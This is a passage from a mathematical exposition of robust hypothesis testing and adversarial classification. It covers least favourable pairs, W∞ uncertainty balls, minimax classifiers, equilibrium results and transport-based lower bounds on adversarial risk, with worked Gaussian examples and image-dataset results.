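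The test multiplies the clipped ratios of successive observations and rejects p₀ when the product reaches 1/α. By stochastic dominance, the expected value of the clipped ratio under any P₀ in the uncertainty set is at most its value under q₀, which is 1. The product is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound holds even if the statistician looks at the data after every observation and stops at any time, and even if the adversary adapts the contamination to earlier observations.

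In the four-point example with α = 0.05, the product must reach 20. Its logarithm grows by 0.44 per observation under q₁ and by 0.61 under the clean p₁, so rejection takes about seven observations under q₁ and five under p₁. Saha and Ramdas extend the method to hypotheses that already contain many distributions before any contamination. They use total variation neighbourhoods and show that, under some conditions, the growth rate approaches the best non-robust rate as η goes to 0.

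In later work, *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) argue that a test designed for the worst pair wastes power when the actual alternative is easier to detect. In their experiment, the null hypothesis is a total variation neighbourhood of size 0.05 around the uniform distribution on four categories. The worst-case test is designed for alternatives within 0.05 of (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25), and its likelihood ratios for the four categories are 1.067, 0.9, 1 and 1. The data actually come from (0.37, 0.08, 0.30, 0.25). The worst-case test gains nothing from the third category's higher probability, because its ratio there is 1.

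Before each new observation, their alternative test estimates the distribution from past observations and computes the best clipped ratio for that estimate. Each ratio has expectation at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so the test remains valid even if the estimate is poor. The table shows the average number of observations before rejection at α = 0.05, over 10,000 simulations.

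| Test | Mean number of observations |
|---|---|
| Worst-case pair | 195.3 |
| Estimated alternative | 98.1 |
| True alternative known in advance | 52.7 |

For very small α, the estimating test needs about as few observations as one that knows the true alternative.

This criticism is strongest when the deviation from the model has natural causes. An adversary who can choose any distribution in the uncertainty set can choose q₁ itself, and then the worst-case test is the right one. Learning the alternative also causes a larger loss when there are many categories. Saha and Ramdas bound this loss, measured in the logarithm of the product, by ln C(n + d − 1, d − 1) for n observations and d categories, where C denotes the binomial coefficient. After 100 observations, the bound is about 12 for four categories and over 300 for a thousand, while rejection at α = 0.05 requires a logarithm of only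 3.

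## Adversarial classification as a robust test between two W∞ balls

For a decision region A, the adversary can raise the error on class 0 to v₀(A) = p₀(A⊕ε) and the error on class 1 to v₁(Aᶜ) = p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε). The adversarial risk of A is therefore

[T·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ)] / (T + 1).

The numerator is the function w_t(A) from the proof of the Huber–Strassen theorem, with the prior ratio T as the threshold t. Finding the most robust classifier is therefore the same problem as finding a minimax single-observation test between the W∞ balls around p₀ and p₁.

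### The game between classifier and adversary

Pydi and Jog describe the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a region A, and the other chooses a pair (p₀′, p₁′) with one distribution from each ball. The payoff is the error

r(A, p₀′, p₁′) = [T·p₀′(A) + p₁′(Aᶜ)] / (T + 1),

which the classifier wants to be small and the adversary wants to be large. If the classifier has to choose before the adversary, the outcome is the lowest adversarial risk that any region achieves. If the adversary has to commit to its pair first, the classifier can fit its region to the moved distributions. This order can only help the classifier, so the resulting error is at most the lowest adversarial risk.

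The running example, with p₀ = N(−1, 1), p₁ = N(1, 1), equal priors and ε = 0.5, shows how much an adversary can lose by committing to a bad attack. Two attacks on the region [0, ∞) reach the worst-case error of 0.309. One shifts each class by the full 0.5 towards the other, and the other moves inputs across the threshold only if they are correctly labelled and within 0.5 of it.

Suppose the adversary commits to the economical attack and the classifier is chosen with knowledge of it. After the attack, [−0.5, 0) contains only class-1 inputs and [0, 0.5) only class-0 inputs. A classifier that outputs 1 on [−0.5, 0) and [0.5, ∞) and 0 everywhere else therefore has an error of 0.067, less than half the clean error of 0.159. By contrast, the full shift produces N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1), for which [0, ∞) is still the best region, so the error stays at 0.309.

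This also proves that no other classifier does better under attack. For any region A and any pair (q₀, q₁) in the two balls,

the lowest error against (q₀, q₁) ≤ the lowest adversarial risk ≤ the adversarial risk of A.

In the example both ends equal 0.309.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a region A* together with a pair (q₀, q₁) such that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. "Pure" means that the classifier doesn't pick its region at random and the adversary doesn't pick its pair at random. (The attack itself may still split the mass at a point.) An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

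- The pair is a worst attack on A*, so q₀(A*) = p₀(A*⊕ε) and q₁(A*ᶜ) = p₁((A*ᶜ)⊕ε).
- A* has the lowest error against q₀ and q₁.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) derives conditions of this kind from the minimax theorem and calls them complementary slackness. "Adversarial Bayes classifier" is the usual term for a region with the lowest adversarial risk.

The second condition alone doesn't make a classifier robust. If we add all the negative rational numbers to [0, ∞), the error against N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1) is still 0.309. But an adversary who sees the new region can move every class-0 input into it, which raises the error to 0.654.

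### The minimax theorem

Pydi and Jog proved that in R^d the order of play makes no difference and that a pure Nash equilibrium exists, for any p₀ and p₁, any budget and any fixed prior ratio. Their statement allows Lebesgue-measurable regions, but for distributions without a density the regions should be Borel, for the reason given earlier. The proof has four steps.

1. The functions v₀ and v₁ are 2-alternating capacities whose cores are the W∞ balls around p₀ and p₁.
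2. By the Huber–Strassen theorem, the balls contain a least favourable pair (q₀, q₁). Let π be its likelihood ratio q₁/q₀, and let A* be the set where π exceeds T.
3. By stochastic dominance, (q₀, q₁) is a worst attack on A*, so the adversarial risk of A* equals r(A*, q₀, q₁).
4. A* is the best region against q₀ and q₁, because it compares their likelihood ratio with T. For every region A, therefore,

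adversarial risk of A* = r(A*, q₀, q₁) ≤ r(A, q₀, q₁) ≤ adversarial risk of A.

So A* is optimal, and an adversary does no worse by committing to (q₀, q₁) in advance. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* interprets such a pair as an optimal adversarial attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* credits Pydi and Jog with the first theorem of this type and gives its own proof.

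Some uncertainty sets have no worst-case pair. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) discusses a classical result for sets of distributions that all have densities with respect to one common measure. For such sets, the smallest possible sum of the two worst-case errors is 1 minus the total variation distance between their closed convex hulls. Some test, possibly randomised, attains this sum, but there may be no pair of distributions that attains the distance.

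That result usually does not apply to W∞ balls, because no single σ-finite measure dominates all the distributions in the ball. In the running example, the adversary can move the mass near any chosen point onto that point, creating an atom, and a σ-finite measure cannot have atoms at uncountably many points. The capacity argument does not require a common dominating measure, and it gives both the pair and a region without randomisation.

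### Where an equilibrium exists

The 2-alternating inequality proves the existence of an optimal region in a much wider class of spaces. Write w(A) = T·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ), and let m be its infimum over all Borel regions. Since w(A∩B) is at least m, the inequality gives

w(A∪B) − m ≤ [w(A) − m] + [w(B) − m].

Let A₁, A₂, … be regions with w(Aₙ) ≤ m + 2⁻ⁿ, and let Bₙ be the union of Aₙ and all later regions. The excesses w(Aₖ) − m for k ≥ n add up to at most 2¹⁻ⁿ, and v₀ is continuous along increasing sets, so w(Bₙ) ≤ m + 2¹⁻ⁿ. The sets Bₙ decrease to a region B, the set of points that belong to infinitely many Aₙ. Since B is contained in Bₙ, v₀(B) ≤ v₀(Bₙ). The complements Bₙᶜ increase to Bᶜ, so v₁(Bₙᶜ) converges to v₁(Bᶜ). Hence w(B) = m, and B is optimal.

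The proof doesn't use compactness, so an optimal region exists in every complete separable metric space. Outside R^d, Pydi and Jog's theorems don't guarantee an optimal region. They use optimal transport instead of capacities and assume that any two points have a midpoint, as in every normed space. For equal priors, they still guarantee a worst-case pair of distributions. For unequal priors, they guarantee only approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy.

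The space does not need midpoints if its closed balls are compact, because the capacity proof then works as it does in R^d. This case includes every finite set of points, whatever the distances between them. The table combines these results.

| Space | Order of play irrelevant | Optimal region | Worst-case pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed balls compact, including R^d | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midpoints exist, equal priors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
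| Midpoints exist, unequal priors | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

Other researchers had used different methods to prove that optimal classifiers exist. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri gave general sufficient conditions in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, wrote the adversarial risk as the clean error plus a weighted perimeter of A. The perimeter term is the probability that A labels an input correctly but an allowed perturbation would make the label wrong. The perimeter approach explains the shape of optimal regions better than the capacity argument, but the capacity argument also supplies the worst-case pair.

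An optimal region can have an irregular boundary. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cites an example by Bungert and colleagues in which every optimal region has at least one boundary point that balls cannot touch from both sides.

### One worst-case pair for every prior ratio

Pydi and Jog fix T before they choose the pair. The Huber–Strassen theorem is stronger because its pair doesn't depend on T. Buja describes such a pair as least favourable for all prior weights and all levels of the type I error at once. For W∞ balls, one pair (q₀, q₁) is therefore the worst attack for every prior ratio, and the optimal regions {π > T} are nested. If class 0 becomes more common, the defender can keep the function π and raise the threshold. A defender who wants to cap the worst-case type I error can use the same function.

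Frank comes closest to stating this for W∞ balls. She shows that a single pair of distributions is the worst case for every surrogate loss (a function φ of a score that training minimises in place of the 0-1 loss). She also constructs a function η̂, in effect the probability of class 1 given the attacked input, and shows that predicting class 1 where η̂ exceeds ½ is optimal. But she fixes the class proportions, and each surrogate loss treats the classes symmetrically, so the result doesn't directly cover other prior ratios.

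Combining it with the Huber–Strassen theorem closes the gap. For a number c below ½, let φ be 1 for scores up to −1, fall linearly to c at score 0, and fall linearly to 0 at score 1. If η is the probability of class 1 at an input, the lowest expected loss there is

min(η, c, 1 − η) = min((1 − c)η, c(1 − η)) + min(cη, (1 − c)(1 − η)).

The terms on the right are the lowest weighted errors when class 1 has weight 1 − c and when it has weight c. Frank's pair maximises their sum, totalled over all inputs. The Huber–Strassen pair maximises each term separately, so any pair that maximises the sum must also maximise each term. The weights cover every ratio as c varies, so Frank's pair is least favourable in Huber and Strassen's sense, by the criterion of Fauß and Zoubir.

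In the running example one can check this property directly. The pair q₀ = N(−0.5, 1) and q₁ = N(0.5, 1) has likelihood ratio π(x) = exp(x), so every region {π > t} is a half-line (s, ∞). Its expansion is (s − 0.5, ∞). Since q₀ is p₀ shifted by 0.5,

q₀(x > s) = p₀(x > s − 0.5),

which is the worst-case probability of the half-line. By symmetry q₁ attains the worst case on the complement. This holds for every s, so the pair is least favourable at every threshold.

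For unequal priors, the robust threshold differs from the clean one. With a budget ε below 1, the log likelihood ratio of the least favourable pair is 2(1 − ε)x, and the best threshold is ln T / (2(1 − ε)). When class 0 is three times as common as class 1, the values are:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Its worst-case error | 0.127 | 0.175 | 0.223 | 0.249 |
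| Worst-case error of the clean threshold, 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.313 |

A stronger adversary makes each observation less informative, so the classifier relies more on the priors. At ε = 0.75, always answering 0 has an error of 0.25. The best threshold barely improves on this, and the clean threshold does worse. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean data, where the threshold 1.10 has an error of 0.148, compared with 0.127 for the threshold 0.55.

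At ε = 0.5, the adversary halves the log likelihood ratio from 2x to x but does not clip it. Under contamination with η = 0.1, the log ratio cannot exceed ln 3.97, or about 1.38. For a reading of 20, the log ratio is 40 without an adversary, 20 under the W∞ model and 1.38 under contamination.

The difference comes from the capacities. Under contamination, the worst-case probability of (s, ∞) never falls below η, so an extreme reading may always be an outlier. Under W∞, this probability falls to zero as s grows, because a class-0 input can reach 20 only if it was already at 19.5 or above. Like the ordinary likelihood ratio test, the W∞ test does not protect against faulty data.

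### Several perturbed observations

Suppose the classifier sees n independent inputs from the same class, and the adversary can move each by up to 0.5. Since the same pair is least favourable for every sample size, the minimax test for equal priors sums the log ratios of q₀ and q₁ and chooses class 1 when the sum of the observations is positive.

Under q₀, the sum of 16 observations has mean −8 and standard deviation 4. It is positive with probability 0.023, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2. Without an adversary, the mean is −16 and the error probability is 0.00003.

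| Number of observations | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without an adversary | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.0013 | 0.00003 |
| Worst-case error | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.023 |

The adversary halves the distance between the means, so the classifier needs four times as many observations for the same error. To get back to an error of 0.00003, it needs 64 observations. For any budget ε below 1, the factor is 1/(1 − ε)².

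These figures hold even if the adversary sees all n inputs before it moves any of them. It can raise the sum by at most 0.5n, and it can do that by shifting every class-0 input to the right by 0.5. Coordinating the moves therefore doesn't help it against this test. No other test has a lower worst-case error, because the adversary can use the same shift against any test.

### Two further examples with normal distributions

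In the running example with equal priors, the robust classifier is the same as the clean one. With many features, the two can differ. Suppose an input has 101 independent features of variance 1. The class means differ by 2 in the first feature and by 0.4 in each of the others, and the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.2. The adversary can then make the class means coincide in the 100 weaker features and reduce the difference in the first to 1.6. The likelihood ratio of the resulting pair depends only on the first feature, and the argument for half-lines again shows that the pair is least favourable at every threshold.

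| Classifier | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary, uses all features | 0.013 | 0.360 |
| Minimax, uses only the strong feature | 0.159 | 0.212 |

The weak features together carry most of the information in clean data, but they are useless to the minimax classifier because the adversary can cancel all their mean differences at once. In general, under this kind of budget, the minimax classifier does not use a feature whose class means differ by at most 2ε.

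A W∞ adversary can also flatten part of the likelihood ratio. Let p₀ = N(0, 1) and p₁ = N(0, 4), so that class 1 has the same mean but twice the standard deviation, and let ε = 0.5. The clean likelihood ratio is ½·exp(3x²/8), which is lowest at 0. To make the classes harder to distinguish, the adversary moves class-0 inputs outwards and class-1 inputs inwards. But moving every class-0 input outwards by 0.5 would leave none between −0.5 and 0.5, so any input found there would have to be from class 1.

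The least favourable pair avoids this. For |x| above about 2.26, the adversary moves each class by the full 0.5. Below that, it gives both classes distributions of the same shape, with a constant ratio of about 0.90. The budget allows this because, for the inputs that end up there, the quantiles of |x| never differ by more than 2ε between the classes.

An input at 0 is thus much weaker evidence for class 0 than its clean ratio of 0.5 implies. With equal priors, the best region without an adversary is |x| > 1.36. Its error is 0.339 on clean data and 0.519 under attack, which is slightly worse than guessing. The minimax region is |x| > 2.35, with a worst-case error of 0.455.

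### Penalised adversaries and randomised classifiers

*Randomization matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) proved that a similar game has no pure Nash equilibrium. Pydi and Jog point out that this result concerns an adversary who is penalized for moving inputs, while their own theorem concerns one with a fixed budget.

Suppose the adversary can again move each input by up to 0.5 but incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, per unit of mass moved. Then no choice of region and attack is stable. The adversary now moves an input only if this turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the region A is neither empty nor the whole line, class-1 inputs in A that can leave A do so, and no class-1 input enters. The part of A within reach of its complement then contains only class-0 inputs. Likewise, the part of the complement within reach of A contains only class-1 inputs. At least one of these strips has positive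 length, so the classifier does better by changing its answer there. If A is empty or the whole line, no move changes an answer, so the adversary leaves the data alone and the classifier does better with [0, ∞).

Under a fixed budget, the adversary can prevent this response by also making moves that change no answer. When it shifts all of class 1 left by 0.5, inputs from [0.5, 1) replace those that leave [0, 0.5). The budget does not penalize these extra moves. If moving inputs is penalized instead, the extra moves only hurt the adversary, so it makes only the moves that change an answer, and the classifier can exploit that attack.

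Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash equilibria in the adversarial examples game* that a mixed equilibrium exists for randomised classifiers from a parametrised family. According to Pydi and Jog, equilibrium proofs of this type use Fan's minimax theorem, which requires a payoff that is convex for one player and concave for the other. Randomisation supplies this structure because the average of two randomised classifiers is also a randomised classifier, whereas the average of two regions is not a region. The Huber–Strassen proof uses unions and intersections of regions instead of averages.

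If all Borel regions are available, randomising doesn't help the classifier against a fixed budget. Against the pair (q₀, q₁), the error of a random region is the average of the errors of the individual regions, and none of these is below the error of A*. Randomising can help if the family of regions is restricted. For example, let class 1 be a point mass at 0, let class 0 put mass ½ on each of −3 and 3, and let ε = 1 with equal priors. Suppose only the regions (−∞, 0.5) and (−0.5, ∞) are available. Each region mislabels half of class 0, and the adversary can push all of class 1 out of either one, so the worst-case error is 0.75. If the classifier instead picks one of the two with equal probability after the adversary has moved, the adversary can push the class-1 input out of at most one of them, and the error falls to 0.5.

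Adding the intersection (−0.5, 0.5) to the family lowers the error to 0.5 without randomisation, because this region labels all of class 0 correctly. With every region available, [−1, 1] has zero error. Networks of a fixed architecture generally don't form a family closed under unions and intersections, so the existence of a pure equilibrium over all regions doesn't imply one for such networks. The value of the unrestricted game is still a lower bound on their adversarial risk.

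## The lowest achievable adversarial risk as a transport cost

The error at the equilibrium is the lowest adversarial risk that any region can achieve. For two equally common classes, it depends only on how much of one class the adversary can pair with inputs of the other class at most 2ε away. Let

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = the smallest value of P(d(X, X′) > 2ε) over all couplings of p₀ and p₁.

This is the smallest share of mass that must travel more than 2ε on the way from one class distribution to the other. In Euclidean space,

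lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)).

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this in 2019 for a more general kind of attack, and Pydi and Jog soon gave a shorter proof. At ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance, and the formula reduces to the one for clean data.

For positive budgets, D_ε is not a distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, with ε = 0.5 and point masses at 0, 1 and 2, D_ε is 0 between neighbours but 1 between the outer two.

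### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Suppose an input x of class 0 and an input x′ of class 1 are at most 2ε apart. The adversary can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier must give them the same label and so misclassify at least one. Bhagoji and colleagues call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable.

Now take any coupling of p₀ and p₁ and any region A. Whenever X and X′ are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies either in A or outside it. In the first case X belongs to A⊕ε, and in the second X′ belongs to (Aᶜ)⊕ε. Therefore

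p₀(A⊕ε) + p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε) ≥ P(d(X, X′) ≤ 2ε).

The best coupling makes the right side 1 − D_ε. The adversarial risk of A is half the left side, so no region has a risk below ½(1 − D_ε).

### A region that reaches the limit

To show that some region comes arbitrarily close to this value, we need a form of Strassen's theorem that measures by how much the set inequality fails:

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = the supremum of p₁(F) − p₀(F^(2ε)) over all Borel sets F.

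For finitely many points, this is the earlier max-flow formula with δ = 2ε. Pydi and Jog treat the general case as an instance of Kantorovich duality for costs that are 0 or 1. As before, one direction is easy, because any excess of p₁(F) over p₀(F^(2ε)) must move farther than 2ε.

Choose F so that the difference is close to D_ε, and let A be its closed expansion F^ε. A class-1 input in F is safe, because the whole ball around it lies in A. A class-0 input is at risk only if it is within ε of A, which puts it in F^(2ε). The adversarial risk of A is therefore at most

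½[p₀(F^(2ε)) + 1 − p₁(F)],

which is close to ½(1 − D_ε).

In the running example, with p₀ = N(−1, 1), p₁ = N(1, 1) and ε = 0.5, the best F is [0.5, ∞). It has probability 0.691 under p₁, and its expansion [−0.5, ∞) has probability 0.309 under p₀. So D_ε is 0.383 and the lowest risk is 0.309. F^ε is [0, ∞), which gives the classifier we already know to be optimal.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem for normal distributions in any dimension. Let the class means be m and −m with a common covariance matrix Σ, and let the adversary add any vector z from a closed, convex set that is symmetric about the origin. The lowest risk is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

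α = the smallest value of √((m − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − z)) over all allowed z.

The adversary shifts each class towards the other by the minimising z, and a linear classifier is optimal. In the earlier example with 101 features, the best shift cancels the mean differences in the 100 weak features and leaves α = 0.8, so the lowest risk is 0.212, as before.

D_ε is 0 exactly when W∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε. The smallest budget at which no classifier beats guessing is therefore half the W∞ distance between the classes. In the running example, that budget is 1. The W∞ distance between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) is infinite, so for every budget there is a classifier that beats guessing.

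### Why midpoints matter

Only the lower bound on the risk used midpoints. The construction of A used just the triangle inequality, so the lowest risk is at most ½(1 − D_ε) in every complete separable metric space, though it can be much smaller in spaces without midpoints.

The formula can fail in the discrete metric, where any two different points are at distance 1. With ε = ½, all points are within 2ε of each other, so D_ε is 0 and the formula gives a lowest risk of ½. But the adversary cannot move any input, because every move has length 1, which is more than ε. Each W∞ ball of radius ε therefore contains a single distribution, and the lowest risk is the clean one, which is 0 if the classes don't overlap.

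The 2022 preprint by Pydi and Jog states the formula for all complete separable metric spaces. But their proof treats an expansion by 2ε as two successive expansions by ε, which is wrong in the discrete metric. The proof requires that any two points at most 2ε apart have some point within ε of both. Spaces with midpoints satisfy this for every ε.

The condition can also hold where exact midpoints are missing, as with digital images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose distance is the largest change in any pixel and the budget is 8 steps. For any two images at most 16 steps apart, averaging them and rounding gives an image within 8 steps of both. With the Euclidean distance, the condition can fail. Two images that differ by one step in each of two pixels are √2 apart, and no image lies within √2/2 of both.

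Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing a different cost. The cost of a pair is 0 if the two inputs' sets of allowed destinations intersect and 1 if they don't. This gives the correct answer in the discrete example, since each input can reach only itself. The sets need not come from a distance, so the result could also cover an adversary who rotates images. Their theorem requires the sets to be closed and non-empty and to satisfy a continuity condition, which holds for balls in Euclidean space. The theorem also guarantees that some classifier attains the lowest risk.

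### The closest pair of distributions in the two balls

D_ε has a second description, which links it to the game between classifier and adversary. In a space with midpoints,

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = the smallest TV(q₀, q₁) over all q₀ within W∞ distance ε of p₀ and q₁ within ε of p₁.

Pydi and Jog prove this with two couplings. The first moves p₀ to q₀, then q₀ to q₁, then q₁ to p₁, for any q₀ and q₁ in the balls. The first and last steps move mass by at most ε each, and the best middle step moves only a share TV(q₀, q₁) of the mass. At most that share travels more than 2ε in total, so D_ε ≤ TV(q₀, q₁).

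For the opposite inequality, we start with a coupling of p₀ and p₁ that attains D_ε. If the two points in a pair are at most 2ε apart, we move both to their midpoint. Otherwise, we leave them where they are. No point moves farther than ε. The resulting distributions q₀ and q₁ have a coupling in which the two points differ with probability D_ε, so the total variation distance between q₀ and q₁ is at most D_ε.

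The lowest error against this pair is ½(1 − TV(q₀, q₁)), which equals the lowest adversarial risk. So for equal priors, the midpoint construction gives a worst-case pair without using capacities.

In the running example, N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1) have total variation distance 0.383, the same as D_ε. The construction gives a different pair, the midpoint pair, when we start from the coupling behind these Gaussians. This coupling pairs 61.7% of each class with inputs exactly 1 away, and the construction leaves the other 38.3% unmoved. With equal priors, both pairs have the same minimum classification error. If class 0 is three times as common as class 1, the minimum error is 0.196 for the midpoint pair and 0.223 for the Gaussian pair, which is least favourable. A pair with the smallest total variation distance thus need not be least favourable in Huber and Strassen's sense.

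### Finite samples as matching problems

Suppose the data consist of n points from each class, all with equal weight. A class-0 point and a class-1 point can be paired if they are at most 2ε apart, and a matching is a set of such pairs in which no point appears twice. If the largest matching has M pairs, then D_ε = 1 − M/n and the lowest risk is M/(2n).

For example, let class 0 have points at 0, 1 and 5, let class 1 have points at 2, 6 and 9, and let ε = 0.5. The pairs within distance 1 are (1, 2) and (5, 6), which form a matching, so D_ε and the lowest risk are both ⅓. A classifier that answers 1 only on [8.5, 9.5] attains this risk, because it gets the points 2 and 6 wrong and the other four right under every attack.

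Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem in this case. By that theorem, the largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest set that contains at least one point from every joined pair. The points a classifier gets wrong under attack always contain at least one point from every joined pair. Conversely, given any set with this property, a classifier that answers 1 on the balls around the remaining class-1 points and 0 elsewhere errs only on points in the set.

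To compute the bound, one calculates the distance from each example in one class to each example in the other, marks the distances above 2ε, and runs a standard assignment algorithm. With 2,000 images per class, there are four million distances.

### Limits for image data

Bhagoji and colleagues did this for the MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) data sets. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, and measured perturbations by Euclidean distance. They also trained networks adversarially on the same two-class problems and attacked these networks on the same images.

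| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy | Budget above which robust training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Three-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even at budgets where training worked, the networks' error under attack was above the limit, and the gap grew with the budget. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10. Robust training failed there at the smallest budget, although an adversary needs a much larger budget to make the two CIFAR-10 classes indistinguishable than it does for the other data sets. Overlap between the classes therefore cannot explain the failure. The true gap may be wider, because a stronger attack could raise the networks' error but not the limit.

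When distance was measured as the largest change in any pixel, the classes were so well separated that the limits were of little interest. Pydi and Jog calculated limits for the same three data sets and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Some of their limits were above zero, so in those cases no classifier could be perfectly accurate under attack, even on the training images.

These networks date from 2019, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still low. In 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reached only 57.7% on all ten classes.

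A limit computed from a sample holds exactly for the images in it, but a classifier may reach that limit by memorising them. The region in the matching argument is a collection of balls around training images, so a classifier that answers 1 only inside it would answer 0 for almost any new image. If a network's adversarial risk on the training images is above the limit, some other classifier does better on those images, but it may not generalise.

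The sample limit tends to underestimate the lowest achievable risk on new images. For any fixed region, the sample error equals the true error on average, and the lowest sample error is never higher than the fixed region's sample error. So the sample limit is, on average, at most the lowest risk under the true distribution. In the running example with one point per class, the two points are within distance 1 of each other with probability 0.223, so the sample limit averages 0.111, far below the true limit of 0.309. Without an adversary, the sample limit is always 0 because two points from continuous distributions never coincide, while the true clean error is 0.159.

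Adding data raises the average sample limit, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, close pairs remain rare until the sample is very large. A small computed limit is therefore only weak evidence that robust classification is possible, whereas a large one is good evidence that it isn't, apart from sampling fluctuations.

### Unequal class sizes

If class 0 is T times as common as class 1, the classes have total weights T/(T+1) and 1/(T+1). The lowest risk is the largest amount of weight that the adversary can pair across the classes within distance 2ε. When T exceeds 1, some of class 0 always stays unpaired, so the lowest risk is at most the weight of class 1, 1/(T+1). A classifier that always answers 0 has exactly this error.

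Pydi and Jog write this as

lowest risk = 1/(T+1) · [1 − the smallest D_ε(q, p₁) over all distributions q ≤ T·p₀].

Here q describes the part of class 0 that the adversary pairs with class 1. The condition q ≤ T·p₀ prevents the adversary from using any input more than once.

The proof needs Strassen's theorem for measures with unequal total mass. In the version Pydi and Jog prove, the smallest class-1 mass that stays without a partner within 2ε is

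the supremum of p₁(F) − T·p₀(F^(2ε)) over all Borel sets F.

The proof begins with finite sets, where it uses linear programming duality. The dual problem has an optimal solution whose variables are all 0 or 1, and the variables equal to 1 define a set F. The proof then extends to general distributions much as it does for equal masses, and the step from F to a region is the same as before.

In the running example with T = 3, the best F is [1.60, ∞). Its p₁-mass is 0.275, and three times the p₀-mass of [0.60, ∞) is 0.165. So 0.110 of class 1 stays unpaired, and the lowest risk is 0.890/4 = 0.223. The corresponding region starts at 1.10, the robust threshold found in the previous section.

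Counting the points that have a neighbour of the other class within distance 2ε can overstate the lowest adversarial risk. For example, let class 0 have points at 0, 1, 3 and 5, let class 1 have points at 2 and 9, and let ε = 0.5. The points 1, 2 and 3 each have a neighbour of the other class within distance 1, but the point 2 can be in only one pair, so the lowest risk is 1/6. A classifier achieves this risk by misclassifying only the point 2.

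### More than two classes

With K classes, the adversary can bring together as many as K inputs, one from each class, if the balls around them share a point. Let μᵢ be the distribution of class i multiplied by its share of the data. After an attack that turns each μᵢ into μ̃ᵢ, the best classifier chooses the class with the most mass at every point. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every μ̃ᵢ. Hence

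lowest risk = 1 − the smallest total mass of λ,

where λ must satisfy λ ≥ μ̃ᵢ for every class and each μ̃ᵢ must lie within the budget of μᵢ. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim derived this formula, which they call a generalised barycentre problem, and showed that it is equivalent to a multimarginal transport problem, one that couples several distributions at once.

The same value can be found by optimising over classifiers. Let ψᵢ(x) be the lowest probability, over all allowed perturbations, that a randomised classifier labels a class-i input x correctly. If the balls around several inputs, each from a different class, share a point, the adversary can move all these inputs there, and the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to at most 1. So the values of ψ for these inputs must also add up to at most 1. The highest guaranteed accuracy is the largest average of ψ under these constraints,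 and for a finite sample, finding it is a linear programme.

Consider three equally likely inputs, one per class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and let ε = 1. The adversary can bring any two of them together, but not all three, because the centre of the triangle is 1.15 from each corner. A classifier that doesn't randomise can guarantee a correct answer for only one of the three inputs, so its risk is at least ⅔. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability at the midpoint of each side, which guarantees each input a correct answer with probability ½ and gives a risk of ½. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can send half of each input's mass to each of the two neighbouring midpoints, where two classes are then equally likely. Randomisation can therefore lower the optimal risk with three classes even when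 every classifier is available, whereas it never does with two.

With ten classes of 1,000 images each, there are 10³⁰ groups containing one image per class, but only 45 million pairs from different classes. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, note that one can keep only the constraints for small groups. Dropping the other constraints can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the risk, though it may be too low. If all three inputs in the example had a common point within reach, the lowest risk would be ⅔, but the constraints for pairs alone would still give ½.

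García Trillos and García Trillos also extend the lower bounds to other losses. For the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, the constraints on ψ stay the same, and the lowest risk is the smallest average of −ln ψ. In the sample with class 0 at 0, 1 and 5 and class 1 at 2, 6 and 9, ψ = ½ at each of the four paired points, and the lowest cross-entropy is ⅔ · ln 2 = 0.462. The 0-1 bound of ⅓ is also a lower bound for the cross-entropy, though a weaker one, because −ln ψ is never less than 1 − ψ.

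The best classifier can also change with the loss. In the sample with unequal classes, the best classifier under the 0-1 loss allows an error at the point 2. Under cross-entropy, the loss would be infinite if the correct class had probability zero there. The best solution instead gives the correct class probability ⅔ at the points 1 and 3 and ⅓ at the point 2.

### How precisely a sample determines the lowest risk

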